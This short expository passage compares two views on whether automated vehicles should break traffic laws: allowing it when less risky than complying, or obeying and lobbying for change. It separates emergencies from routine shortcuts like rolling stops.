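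Reed and colleagues would let a vehicle break a rule when doing so carries less risk than complying, although they acknowledge that comparing the two risks is "far from trivial". Koopman and Widen say that automated vehicles should obey traffic laws, and that manufacturers who find a law too restrictive should lobby to change it. The two positions conflict less in emergencies than in routine driving. Other drivers understand why a car would edge past a red light to let an ambulance through, and might do the same. Rolling through a stop sign at night saves only a few seconds, and is safe only if the sensors haven't missed anyone.
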